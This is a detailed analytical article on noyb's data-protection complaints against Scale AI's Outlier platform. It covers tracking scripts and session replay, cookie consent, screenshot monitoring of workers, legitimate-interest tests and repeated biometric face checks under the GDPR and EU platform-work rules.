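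Many of these tools record a session without filming the screen. The script copies the page's structure and text, then logs every change and when it happened, including pointer movements, each letter typed in a box and each new answer that appears. The browser sends this log to the tool's provider in batches. To replay the session, the provider's software rebuilds the page and applies the changes in order, which looks like a video.

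This probably explains noyb's claim that the tracking recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. More likely, the script logged them all and sent a batch every few seconds, since checking the keyboard only that often would miss most of what a person typed.

Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan warned in *No boundaries* (2017) that these tracking scripts recorded the entire contents of the pages people visited as well as their keystrokes. On a task page, the contents can include the client's instructions and the models' answers. *Data Exfiltration by Hotjar Revisited* (2023) found that Hotjar, a widely used tool, respected Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow the user. But the browser still had to connect to Hotjar, and a dishonest website owner could trick the tool into recording people who had turned the setting on.

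A replay covers only the pages that contain the script, whereas Scale AI's own screen tool can also capture other tabs and notifications. But a replay can reveal more about those pages than screenshots can, because the provider can store the log as searchable text, and the log may include text the worker typed and then deleted.

The website owner can usually set the tool to mask text, so that the replay shows blocks instead of words. A masked replay of an Outlier session would show how fast someone worked and where they hesitated, but not the task. The CNIL says a company should choose a tool's features according to its purpose, and should prefer a tool that handles less data if it serves that purpose.

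According to Bot Mutiny, DiPLab found that the file from an Outlier session could be turned into a video of the work from start to finish. This is good evidence that the log was detailed, but it doesn't show that anyone at Scale AI or the analytics firm watched a replay. Whether the replay included clients' material depends on the masking settings.

### Which companies received what

Popular AI reports noyb's claim that TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig and Datadog received technical data while people used Outlier. The first three help companies advertise. Sprig runs short surveys inside a website, and Datadog helps companies find errors and slow pages.

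Ghostery, which makes a tracker blocker and is not involved in the dispute, publishes figures on the trackers it sees on popular websites. Its *outlier.ai*, which covers Outlier's site, lists all five of these services and Fullstory.

| Service | Usual purpose | What noyb says it received | How often Ghostery saw it across the site's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Advertising | IP address, identifiers, page details | 61.76% |
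| TikTok | Advertising | IP address, identifiers, page details | 59.41% |
| LinkedIn | Advertising | IP address, identifiers, page details | 2.96% |
| Datadog | Finding technical faults | IP address, identifiers, page details | 44.6% |
| Sprig | Surveys | IP address, identifiers, page details | 22.82% |
| Fullstory | Session replay | Cursor activity and keyboard input | 68.41% |

These figures make it hard to deny that the trackers ran on Outlier's website, but they don't show that the trackers ran on task pages in Europe. They cover the whole site, including public pages, and don't separate European visitors from others. An advertising tracker on a recruitment page would be unremarkable. The workers' own recordings are needed to show that the trackers kept running after a worker logged in and started a task.

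LinkedIn's tracker is the weakest example in the list because Ghostery detected Facebook's and TikTok's trackers about 20 times as often as LinkedIn's. noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser nevertheless named LinkedIn before Facebook in her question about workers' tasks. LinkedIn's tracker may have run only on certain pages or during a recruitment campaign. It could still have been on a complainant's task page, and one recording would be enough to show that.

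Ghostery lists 39 services on the site and an average of 10.4 on each page load, so noyb's figure of up to 19 is plausible for a session that covers several pages. But these totals depend heavily on what counts as a tracker. Ghostery's list includes Google's fonts and Amazon's hosting, which many people would leave out. The DiPLab report counts a different mix of 16 tools, since Laura Carrer of IrpiMedia says they record biometric data and social media activity as well as behaviour on the platform.

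Advertising and analytics companies also use the data differently. A company that pays Datadog to find faults wants Datadog to store the data and show it what went wrong. An advertising network has its own use for the data, because knowing more about people helps it sell advertisements. For session replay, the CNIL bases a provider's legal role on this difference. A provider that handles the data only for its customer is a processor. If it also uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and shares responsibility with the website owner for collecting the data.

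The September 2025 version of Scale AI's privacy policy says that advertising and social media networks handle workers' information under their own policies, and that Scale AI has "no control over" these networks. Scale AI would therefore struggle to argue that the networks were acting only on its instructions.

Fullstory may have held a record of everything a worker typed, but under a contract that let it do little with that record. Facebook probably received far less about each session and could do more with the data.

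### What the traffic recordings can prove

The complaints rely on HAR files, which are logs of the requests a browser makes. Anyone can create one by opening the browser's developer tools, working as usual and then saving the log. For each request, the file lists the time, the destination and often the exact data the browser sent.

A recording can therefore prove that a worker's browser sent a particular page address to Facebook at 10:14. The analysis that Hetzscholdt published rightly distinguishes this from proof that sending the address was unlawful. The recording doesn't show whether the worker had agreed to the tracker, whether the recipient was a processor or a controller, how long it kept the data or what it did with them.

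A recording sometimes offers a clue about consent. If it shows a request to TikTok before the worker answered the cookie banner, the worker can't have agreed to it on that visit, though they might have agreed on an earlier one. To rule out earlier consent, a regulator would need Scale AI's log of people's choices and the settings that determined which trackers loaded.

HAR files can also miss transfers. Ghostery saw Segment on Outlier's site more often than any other service, at 76.48%. Segment gathers data about a website's users and can forward it to other companies from its own servers. The worker's browser isn't involved in the forwarding, so a HAR file would show the data going to Segment but not where Segment sent it. If Scale AI used Segment this way, more companies may have received data than the HAR files show.

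The files are plain text and someone could alter them, so a regulator has reason to repeat the test with its own account. There is little reason to suspect tampering here, though, because faking the files would be a serious risk for noyb when Scale AI holds records that could expose it. It is more likely that Scale AI has changed its website since the workers made their recordings. The regulator would then have to rely on the company's old settings and logs.

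### Whether Big Tech could see the tasks

Steinfeld Leiser asked why two social networks should know *which* tasks people work on. In one version of its headline, Euronews widened this to ask why Big Tech should "see your tasks". A company may need only a page address to know which task someone has open, but to see the task it needs the prompt and the answers. What a company could see also depends on whether it is a customer of Scale AI, receives a tracker's data, or both.

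A customer can see the tasks it has paid for, since the finished work is the product. Scale AI's 2025 policy allows the company to share what workers write for a customer's tasks. It also lets Scale AI give customers a worker's name, location, education, skills and information about their activity on the platform, to match people to projects or show that it has confirmed their identity. The narrower July 2024 policy mentioned sharing personal information with customers only to show that Outlier had checked the worker's identity. Workers usually aren't told who the customer is.

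The policies are strong evidence that Scale AI permits itself to give customers workers' names, but not of how often it does so. noyb's complaint about trackers concerns a separate issue. A developer that buys a physicist's judgement of two answers needs to see the judgement but has less reason to know the physicist's name, although it may want to confirm that the judgement came from a physicist.

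A company could learn through trackers about tasks it didn't buy, which is the situation Steinfeld Leiser has in mind. There is good evidence that Facebook and TikTok received some technical data from Outlier's website. The recordings would still have to show that this data came from task pages and that the page details named the project. Popular AI doesn't include the text of tasks in the data it lists for the advertising services. The evidence so far better supports the claim that these companies could know someone was working, and perhaps on which project, than the claim that they could see the person's tasks.

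A company that develops AI models might be able to connect one of Outlier's project code names with a competitor, though most of the names would mean nothing to TikTok. The AI developer could then count the people on the project and see which countries they were in and when the work began. Google would presumably not want Meta to have that information about a Google project, so Scale AI's customers have their own reason to ask what the trackers sent, whatever they think about workers' privacy.

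Meta could receive data both as a customer and through Facebook's tracker. As a customer, it could have a worker's answers and possibly their name. Through the tracker, it could have their Facebook account and working hours. If Meta could match these records, using details such as a name, an email address or the times of the tasks, it would know which of its users had written which answers. noyb does not claim in its three accusations that Meta has done this.

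Outlier's pages also carried trackers linked to other Scale customers. Ghostery found Google's tag on 72.72% of the pages and X's advertising tracker on 61.88%. X was bought in 2025 by xAI, which noyb also names as a customer. These companies could in principle link a worker to a task in the same way as Meta, but Meta also has a 49% stake in Scale.

Meta's 49% stake might matter because Scale AI's policy allows it to share personal information with "affiliates" to provide, improve, protect and promote its services. Companies generally use that word for businesses under common control. A 49% stake probably wouldn't amount to common control, but the policy doesn't define "affiliates". A regulator could ask Scale AI whether it has ever shared workers' data with Meta under this clause.

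The policy says people can log in to Outlier with a Facebook or Google account, and that Scale AI then receives their name, email address, country and age range. Facebook or Google also learns that the person uses Outlier. Workers who log in through Facebook can expect it to know this, but they have much less reason to expect it to receive a report each time they open a task.

Carrer also claims that data from these tools go to AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, which would be more serious. This claim seems to be about the identity checks, not the tasks. Hetzscholdt notes that Persona, the firm that runs those checks, lists the same three companies as possible subcontractors but doesn't use every subcontractor for every service. The list is a reason to ask where workers' identity documents went, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI could watch people do tasks for Google.

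### The consent rule for trackers

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent for trackers, with two exceptions. One covers trackers used only to transmit a communication, and the other covers trackers strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. A cookie that keeps a worker logged in would normally be exempt. An advertising tracker would need consent, because Outlier can offer tasks without it.

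Session replay doesn't qualify either, in the CNIL's view, since websites can provide their services without it. The regulator discusses three purposes: finding technical faults, making a site easier to use and helping customers who report a problem. Preventing fraud and supervising workers are not among them. A company that uses replay for another purpose must itself make sure the use is lawful. The CNIL also says companies should not use replay to target advertisements at people who have visited their site.

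This guidance gives noyb only limited support because it is a non-binding draft, open for comment until April 2026, and the CNIL wrote it for websites in general. Scale AI could argue that catching people who use someone else's account is strictly necessary on a platform like Outlier, but it would first have to say that it used Fullstory for that purpose.

Scale AI's 2025 policy gives legitimate interests as the legal basis for using automatically collected data to promote and improve its services. Legitimate interests can justify a company's use of data under the GDPR, but the ePrivacy rule still requires a website to get consent before it puts a non-essential tracker on someone's device.

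Outlier's current cookie policy says that it uses a consent tool and lets people choose whether to accept functional, analytical and targeting cookies, according to Hetzscholdt. This could be Scale AI's best defense against the complaint about trackers, because the five workers may have clicked "accept". It is a stronger defense than the company has for the face checks, because a cookie banner can let people refuse and keep working.

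The result would then depend on what happened in each worker's browser. If trackers loaded before a worker chose, or after they refused, Scale AI would have very little defence for the non-essential ones. If the worker accepted, the dispute would be about what the banner told them. The CNIL says people should see a short label and description for each purpose before they choose. Someone who accepts "targeting" cookies on a recruitment page may not realise that the same trackers will still be running when they grade a model's answers.

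As the controller, Scale AI has the burden of proving that workers consented. For cookies, the CNIL accepts evidence of how the consent process worked, so Scale AI may not need a separate record for each worker. It would still need to show which banner was on the site at the time and that the banner controlled the trackers. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the trackers have to stop when they do.

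Scale AI can't avoid this by saying, as it does in its policy, that it "cannot be responsible for" the advertising networks. The Fashion ID case of 2019 concerned a German clothing retailer that had put Facebook's Like button on its website. The EU's Court of Justice held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. The CNIL cites this ruling in its draft. If regulators apply it to Outlier, Scale AI's disclaimer might cover Facebook's later use of the data, but not the sending of that data to Facebook.

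Deccan AI, a competitor that also recruits experts for AI training work, says in its policy that analytics, session replay and marketing tools stay off unless a worker turns them on, and that workers who refuse them keep their access to the platform. A traffic recording might show otherwise, but if the policy is accurate, Scale AI would find it harder to argue that the work requires these trackers.

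### How common this kind of sharing is

Outlier is not the only workplace tool that sends data to outsiders. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), published in May by researchers at Northeastern University in Boston, examined nine products that employers use to track their staff. All nine gave third parties information that identified workers, such as names, email addresses and employers. The researchers counted 121 instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Sharing was much more common in web browsers (104 instances) than in mobile apps (39), with some counted in both.

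All nine products also sent information about people's online activity, such as IP addresses, the pages they visited and unique identifiers. noyb makes a similar allegation about the advertising trackers on Outlier. Together, the products contacted 145 third-party domains, and each contacted between 14 and 54. Those numbers aren't directly comparable with noyb's 19 trackers, because one company can use several domains.

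The study's findings are in one respect worse than the complaint about advertising trackers, because a name or an email address identifies a person directly, while an IP address and a cookie do so only if the recipient can match them to that person. According to the study, data brokers sell services that link an email address to a person's name, home address and phone number. Of the 121 instances, 76 involved managers' data and 45 involved other workers' data.

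The study didn't test Outlier, but Hubstaff, which makes Outlier's on-screen timer, was one of the nine it did test. Outlier may use a different version or different settings, so the result may not apply to Outlier. A regulator should still look at the timer's traffic as well as the trackers on Outlier's own pages. Scale AI can easily justify recording people's hours, but that wouldn't justify a timer that also passed their details to advertisers.

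In *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that monitoring apps shared workers' data with Facebook and a Russian search engine. She also describes managers who tracked a pharmacist's appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. Data sent to Facebook may never affect someone's job as the pharmacist's data did, but neither the worker nor the employer has much control over where they go next. noyb accuses Outlier of exposing workers to both kinds of monitoring.

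Because so many products do this, Scale AI has a plausible innocent explanation. Marketing staff may have added trackers to the whole website to measure recruitment, and perhaps nobody removed them from the pages where people work. If so, tracking people at work was an oversight, but the consent rule would still apply.

The study also found that only two of the nine companies, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, publicly named the third parties that received data, and even their lists left out some of the recipients that the researchers found in testing. Scale AI says it discloses its practices, and its privacy policies mention advertising networks in general terms. To check whether that disclosure is complete, a regulator would have to compare it with what workers' browsers sent.

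## Screen recording, and whether workers can refuse it

Apart from the trackers, Scale AI has its own tool that takes pictures of workers' screens on some projects. The company describes it in a notice to workers dated 19 August 2026, and Popular AI details the terms.

The complaints don't challenge this tool. None of their three accusations, as Rijo lists them, concerns screen images. noyb objects to a log of typing and mouse movements, but that log allegedly came from Fullstory, so Scale AI's limits on its own tool wouldn't necessarily cover it. The notice may also be newer than the events in the complaints. According to EconoTimes, the Dutch worker recorded the browser traffic on 22 May 2026, three months earlier.

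The tool still matters to the dispute because Scale AI publicly defends its practices by saying that workers consent to them, while the notice gives a legal basis other than consent for using the tool.

### What the tool records

On projects that use it, the tool takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, and in some circumstances it records video. An image can include other browser tabs, notifications, personal content and information about other people. Scale AI says the tool can't use the webcam or microphone, and can't log typing beyond what appears on the screen. The company deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions.

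Someone who works six hours a day on such a project produces 360 images a day, or 1,800 in five days. Scale AI may hold all 1,800 at once, because the oldest are less than a week old. For a person who works every day, the total would level off at about 2,520.

The longer private material stays on the screen, the more of these images it is likely to appear in, whereas video would capture all of it. A notification that appears for five seconds has roughly a one in twelve chance of being in an image, so a worker who gets 24 in a day can expect Scale AI to capture about two. A bank statement left open for three minutes will appear in about three images. Workers can close other tabs and mute notifications, but freelancers often use the same computer for work and private life, and will sometimes forget.

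Meridial, another platform that pays people for online tasks, goes further. It says in its privacy policy that it may record the full screen during tasks and may use the camera to check workers' faces, track their eyes and confirm that they are present. But it promises that an indicator will show when recording is on, and that only designated quality and compliance staff can see the recordings.

Scale AI also uses software to look for violations in what the tool captures. After a detection, the company can suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases because of a single image. With this many images, even very accurate software would make mistakes. A thousand people who each produced 1,800 images a week would produce 1.8 million in total. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, it would raise 18 false alarms that week. Up to 18 people a week could then wrongly lose pay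 or their accounts, unless someone at Scale AI properly checked each detection.

A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account after about three days of work, at roughly five hours a day. The company emailed to say that they had breached its policy, gave no proper answer to their questions and paid none of the $20 to $30 they were waiting for. There is no sign that a screen image was involved, but a mistaken detection could have the same result.

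Workers would also find it hard to prove that the software had flagged an image by mistake. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* prohibit copying project material outside the platform and sharing screenshots of it, so a worker who kept their own record of a session might be breaking another rule. The best evidence would often be the images from the minutes before and after the flagged one, but Scale AI deletes those after a week unless it selects them too.

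### Two meanings of consent

Scale AI's public statement that workers consent can be reconciled with its notice, which gives legitimate interests rather than GDPR consent as the legal basis for the screen tool. Before a website can capture someone's screen, the browser asks which screen or window to share, and nothing is captured until the person agrees. A worker who agrees has consented in the everyday sense, but Scale AI treats the prompt only as technical permission and relies on legitimate interests for its legal right to use the images. The public statement also covered the company's practices in general, and Scale AI may rely on GDPR consent for some of the others.

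The prompt is little evidence of how much choice Scale AI gives workers, because browsers show it whenever a website tries to capture a screen. It would appear even if a company didn't care what its workers wanted.

Workers could also withdraw consent later without giving a reason, but an objection has to be based on their own situation, and Scale AI can override it by showing compelling reasons. A worker whose partner receives hospital messages on the same computer would have a good objection, but would have to explain the situation to the company.

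For that reason, it matters that companies tell people which basis they are using. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers it unfair for a company to tell people it is relying on their consent when it is relying on something else. Scale AI has a reasonable defence, since the notice it gives workers names the right basis and the looser wording came in a statement to the press. But it can't then use "workers consent" as a legal justification for the screen tool.

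### Whether a worker is free to refuse

Scale AI says workers can refuse screen monitoring. If they do, they can't start or continue paid sessions on a project that requires it, but they keep their Outlier accounts and can work on other projects.

Under the GDPR, people give consent freely only if they have a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines say employees are unlikely to be able to consent freely to an employer's request, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of saying no. The guidelines allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In one example, a film crew wants to film in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear can work at similar desks elsewhere in the building during filming.

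Outlier says its workers are contractors, in which case the guidance on employees doesn't automatically apply to them. This probably makes little difference, because the EDPB says an imbalance of power can exist in other relationships too, and Outlier decides whether a contractor gets any more work. A contractor with several good clients is in a stronger position than most employees, but one who relies on Outlier for the rent may be in a weaker position, because the platform doesn't guarantee any hours.

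Scale AI's best argument is that unmonitored projects are like the other desks. The EDPB accepts that a company can offer a real choice by also providing a genuinely equivalent version without the extra use of data. If a chemist can refuse monitoring on one project and start a similar one that afternoon at the same rate, they lose almost nothing by refusing.

But whether workers can freely refuse depends on what else is in the queue. If the monitored project pays $30 an hour and the only alternative pays $15, refusing costs $90 over a six-hour day. If there is no alternative, it costs $180. Workers describe queues that stay empty for days or weeks, so many probably couldn't count on finding an equivalent project. Their consent would be invalid, and Scale AI can't easily tell in advance who they are, so it was sensible of the company not to rely on consent.

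Scale AI may still need workers' consent, however, because the ePrivacy rule that requires consent for most trackers covers access to information on a person's device more generally. If a regulator decided that capturing a screen counts as such access, Scale AI would need valid consent as well as a legal basis under the GDPR, unless the images were strictly necessary for a service the worker had asked for. Scale AI could argue that the worker asked for a monitored project, but the worker could reply that they asked for paid work and the company chose to monitor it.

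### The test for legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-part test. Its purpose must be legitimate, its use of the data must be necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* explain the test and warn companies against choosing this basis automatically, though they also say it isn't a last resort for rare cases.

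The 2024 text was a draft for public comment. Digital Policy Alert reports that the EDPB adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, so some details may have changed. Such guidelines aren't legally binding, but organisations across the EU widely follow them, according to *GDPR* (2024), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

#### Purpose

Scale AI should pass the first part easily. Preventing fraud, protecting clients' secrets and paying people correctly are all lawful aims, and the trade in Outlier accounts shows that the fraud is real. The company also makes money by keeping its clients happy, but a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reports that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in a case about the Dutch tennis association.

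#### Necessity

The second part, which is harder, requires Scale AI to show that no method less intrusive to workers could reasonably achieve the same purpose just as well. A timer provides most of what is needed to calculate pay. The tool is most useful for catching people who paste in answers from a chatbot, so it makes sense to ask whether it is necessary for that purpose.

Suppose a worker opens a chatbot on the same screen for 20 seconds during each task. If the tool takes one image a minute, it has a one in three chance of capturing the chatbot during any given task, and about a 98% chance of capturing it at least once over ten tasks. At 20 minutes per task, ten tasks take a little over three hours.

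With one image every ten minutes, the chance falls to one in thirty per task. Reaching a 97% chance would take about 100 tasks, or 33 hours of work. But the tool would take 36 images in a six-hour day instead of 360. Scale AI would need more time to catch people who habitually cheat this way, but it would still catch nearly all of them.

Scale AI could reply that it needs to catch cheating quickly, because a delay might mean a client receives 100 machine-written answers instead of ten. On a project that lasts a few days, the cheat might finish and leave before the company notices. These are good reasons to take frequent screenshots when workers are new or projects are short, but weaker reasons to take one every minute when someone has done honest work for months.

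There are other ways to collect less:

| Alternative | What it could still catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One image every ten minutes | Habitual use of a chatbot | Occasional cheating |
| Images only after a warning sign, such as a long pasted answer | Copying that leaves a trace in the task | Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer |
| Images of the Outlier window only | Idle time and sudden blocks of text | A chatbot in another window |
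| Letting workers delete private images and give up the pay for those minutes | Most cheating, since deleting the evidence costs money | Cheats who accept the lower pay |
| Closer review of finished work | Poor answers | Good answers that a chatbot wrote |

Some of these are already in use elsewhere. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, has long taken a screenshot about every ten minutes on hourly jobs and let freelancers delete screenshots if they give up the pay for that time. But clients can see the screenshots, which would be a problem if one showed someone's private messages.

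None of the alternatives catches everything that an image every minute would. The legal test is whether another method would work as well, so Scale AI could argue that each of them fails. But it would need figures to support this, such as how many cheats the tool catches and how many review alone would have caught. A combination of methods might also work as well as the current one. For example, Scale AI could watch new workers closely, then take images less often unless someone's work looks suspicious.

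#### Balance

Even a necessary measure fails if it harms workers too much. Scale AI can point out that the tool runs only during paid sessions on certain projects, and that workers start it themselves and know it is there. The tool deletes most images within a week and does not use the webcam. A worker who opens only the task reveals very little. The images may also protect other people, such as the chatbot users whose conversations some workers read.

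On the other side, the tool records a private computer, often in the worker's home, and the worker can't control what appears on the screen. A friend who sends a message during a session hasn't agreed to be recorded and won't know that Scale AI has an image of the message. If the message mentions an illness, the image may contain health data, which the GDPR doesn't allow a company to process on the basis of legitimate interests alone. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB's draft also cautions that some security measures involve extensive and possibly intrusive analysis of people's communications, and that this affects the balance of interests. That warning concerns network security, but a tool that captures images of people's messages raises much the same problem.

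The penalties count against Scale AI more than the images do. An image does little harm if nobody looks at it and it disappears after seven days. Losing pay because of an image can do a worker a lot of harm, particularly if they can't see the image or get an answer. Scale AI could keep the tool and still improve its position considerably by showing workers the image behind a detection and having a person review it before withholding any money.

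A regulator could reasonably accept some screen monitoring on projects where the risk of fraud is high or the material is sensitive. Capturing an image every minute for everyone on a project would be harder to justify, and penalizing a worker on the basis of one image would be hardest. The French regulator has already fined a company for monitoring that included regular captures of employees' screens.

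### How common screen monitoring is

Scale AI could also argue that people who work online expect this. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed online platform workers in 15 EU countries together with the European Labour Authority and received almost 4,000 responses.

| Type of monitoring | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Time tracking | 78% |
| Monitoring of messages and other communications | 67% |
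| Screen monitoring, through screenshots and logging of keystrokes | 53% |

Monitoring is especially common in Outlier's line of business. More than half of people in "AI services" work under what Eurofound calls "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance with rankings, limited choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Only 5% work under "low control", the arrangement closest to traditional freelancing.

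The survey doesn't look at Outlier specifically, and it groups screenshots with keystroke logging, so it can't show how many people are monitored with a tool like Scale AI's. Respondents also can't report monitoring they don't know about. Still, the results make it hard to claim that Outlier's screen tool is unusual.

The GDPR takes people's reasonable expectations into account, and common practice can affect those expectations. But they are only one part of the balance, and the EDPB warns in its draft that people can't reasonably expect a practice just because it is common in an industry. Otherwise, companies could make any kind of surveillance lawful by all adopting it. The survey also can't show that monitoring is necessary for Outlier's work, since many platforms may use it because it is cheap.

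If anything, the figures raise doubts about whether screen monitoring is necessary, because 47% of respondents didn't report it. Some of them do work that is easier to check, such as teaching online, so the comparison with Outlier is loose. But platforms that don't monitor screens presumably also have to deal with fraud and pay people correctly, and a regulator could ask Scale AI why it can't use their methods.

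Screen monitoring affects 57% of surveyed workers aged 18 to 34, but 38% of those aged 50 to 65. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to find platforms that monitor them less. If so, being able to refuse monitoring depends partly on having a better platform to move to, which a new worker on Outlier often won't have.

EU law is also becoming stricter about what platforms may collect. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects platform workers whether they are employees or contractors. It prohibits platforms from monitoring private conversations. Scale AI's tool isn't designed to do that, but a screenshot taken while a message is on the screen could capture part of a conversation. The company could reduce the risk by hiding notifications in screenshots before they leave the worker's computer,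 or by capturing only the windows a project needs.

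## Face scans and identity documents

A screen image can show what someone did on a task but not whether that person owns the account, so Outlier checks this with Persona, a San Francisco firm founded in 2018. According to *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst* (Vorkul, 2026), Persona passed a billion checks in 2025 and has more than 4,000 client companies, including Etsy, LinkedIn, OpenAI and Anthropic.

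### How a check works

Persona's privacy policy for another client, the job site Indeed, describes the basic steps of an identity check. A person photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Persona checks that the document is genuine and that the selfie shows the person pictured on it, and may compare their details with other companies' records. It then sends Indeed the result. The face video that Outlier workers also had to send makes it harder to cheat by holding up someone else's photograph.

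Face comparison software usually turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, known as a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. The software scores the similarity and accepts any score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, a worker whose selfie scores 0.83 against their passport photo passes. Another genuine worker, with a nine-year-old passport photo and a poor webcam, might score 0.66 and fail. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would let this worker in but would also let in more impostors.

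Scale AI's September 2025 privacy policy allows repeat checks "at regular intervals" but doesn't specify how often. The July 2024 version mentioned neither facial measurements nor repeat checks, only that workers might have to prove their identity "in certain instances", so someone who joined that year could reasonably have expected to show a passport once.

Before she began selling sewing patterns on Etsy, a woman whom Vorkul calls Johanna uploaded a copy of her driving licence, which she considered a small risk. Three years later, she too was surprised when Etsy asked for a photo of her identity card and a live selfie, and she did not complete the process.

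noyb says Outlier repeated the checks without explanation, but the published accounts don't give the number of checks or the time between them. A regulator could get both from Persona's or Scale AI's records. Scale AI has some reason not to announce checks in advance, because someone renting out an account could then arrange to be available. But it could still tell a worker whether a check was routine or due to something suspicious.

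### How long Scale AI keeps the data

Scale AI keeps facial measurements for up to two years after a worker's last interaction with the platform. The policy doesn't define "interaction", so logging in once to download a tax form might restart the two years.

The two-year limit covers the measurements, but not the selfies, videos and identity documents. The policy allows Scale AI to keep those for as long as it needs them for its stated purposes. This weakens the protection considerably, since anyone with the selfie and suitable software can measure the face again.

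The British government's login service deletes selfie biometrics much sooner, after 30 days, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*.

In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona promises to delete facial measurements as soon as a check is complete, but this applies only to services where Persona is the controller. Its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) covers checks it runs for clients and refers people to the client's own privacy information. Persona also lets clients choose whether data is stored in the US or the EU and gives them detailed control over how long it is kept, so Scale AI could probably have chosen a shorter period than two years.

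Repeat checks require some record of the worker's face for comparison, but Scale AI no longer needs it for that purpose once the worker has left. It might still want to keep the record in case of a legal dispute, or to recognise a banned worker who opens a new account.

### When a face image becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, a stored passport photo is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the unique identification of the person, for example by creating a face template to match a selfie with the passport. A staff member comparing the same two pictures by eye would involve no biometric data.

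Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception applies. It gives the same protection to data about health, religion and sexual orientation. One reason to protect faces so strictly is that, as Vorkul points out, people can't reset them after a leak as they can a password. In 2019, facial recognition data and a million fingerprints were found exposed online.

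Scale AI would probably fail if it argued that Persona only confirms who someone is and doesn't identify unknown people. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that "confirm" an identity, the regulation's preamble mentions authentication as well as identification, and the EDPB treats both as covered by Article 9.

A company that uses biometric data needs an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis. The September 2025 policy names no exception. It gives legitimate interests as the basis for identity checks, which is not an Article 9 exception even when the checks are meant to prevent serious fraud. Scale AI may have asked for consent on a separate screen before the selfie, as companies often do, so a regulator would need to check what each worker was shown.

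### Which exceptions Scale AI could use

The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires the worker to agree specifically to the use of their biometric data and to be free to refuse. A worker who refuses the screen tool loses access to some projects, but noyb says workers must pass the face check to earn any money. That makes consent harder to defend for face checks than for screen images.

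Scale AI could largely solve this problem by offering another way to prove identity. Its policy says workers may have an alternative "under certain circumstances" but doesn't list them. Amazon's *About Facial Data* describes face verification as an option for some sellers and says the company collects the images with their consent. If every European worker on Outlier had an alternative that was about as quick, their consent to face scans could well be valid. Offering an alternative only to people whose cameras don't work would do little to make everyone else's consent valid.

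The other exceptions fit less well:

- **Employment law.** A company can use biometric data where this is necessary to meet its obligations under employment law. Scale AI would have to rely on such obligations towards people it says it doesn't employ.
- **Substantial public interest.** This requires a basis in EU or national law. EU tax rules make many platforms collect sellers' names, addresses and tax numbers, but don't require them to measure faces.
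- **Legal claims.** Scale AI might need to keep a selfie for a dispute over a suspended account. It would be hard to justify routine checks of everyone this way.

Countries can also have their own rules, so the four regulators may reach different answers. Dutch law has had an exception for biometric data needed for authentication or security, which could help Scale AI with the complaint in The Hague. But in 2019 an Amsterdam court refused to apply it to a shoe shop that used fingerprints to prevent fraud at the till, because the shop had not shown that passes or codes would be inadequate.

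In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for confirming someone's identity. It would apply only if the person alone controls the biometric data or the means needed for the check, for example when the template stays on their phone. A system in which Persona or Scale AI holds the template would not obviously qualify.

### Confirming an identity and searching for one

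A one-to-one check compares a worker's selfie with that worker's own document or an earlier selfie. A one-to-many search compares a face with every face in a database to identify the person. Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photos from the internet, sells these searches to police forces. Several European authorities have fined or banned the company, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*.

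Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive prohibits platforms from using automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. The directive's preamble allows for one-to-one checks, which compare a worker's data only with their own record, if they are otherwise lawful, for example under the GDPR. A platform therefore still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to run them.

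One reason for the stricter rule is that the chance of a false match grows with the number of faces searched. Suppose software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. An impostor then has a one in a million chance of passing a one-to-one check. But if the software compares an honest new worker with 100,000 stored faces, it has about a 10% chance of matching them with at least one stranger. If the platform treats a match as proof of a duplicate account, it might ban that worker before their first task.

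A search would still be a good way for Scale AI to catch one person running ten accounts or a banned worker returning under another name, neither of which a one-to-one check reliably detects. But the directive very probably prohibits such a search, at least where the aim is to establish who the worker is.

As described, the complaints don't allege that Outlier ran such searches. A regulator should still ask whether it did, because Vorkul reports that Persona's checks go far beyond confirming identity, and the two-year retention period would make searches for returning workers possible. The deadline for countries to adopt the directive came five weeks after the complaints, so Article 7 is more relevant to what Outlier may do now than to whether its earlier checks were lawful.

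### Whether repeated scans are necessary

noyb made a similar complaint about face checks against the airline Ryanair in 2023. As Biometric Update's *Privacy group challenges Ryanair's use of facial recognition* explains, Ryanair did not require the verification from customers who booked on its own website or app. noyb concluded that there was no reasonable justification for it, while Ryanair said its biometric and non-biometric procedures both complied with the GDPR.

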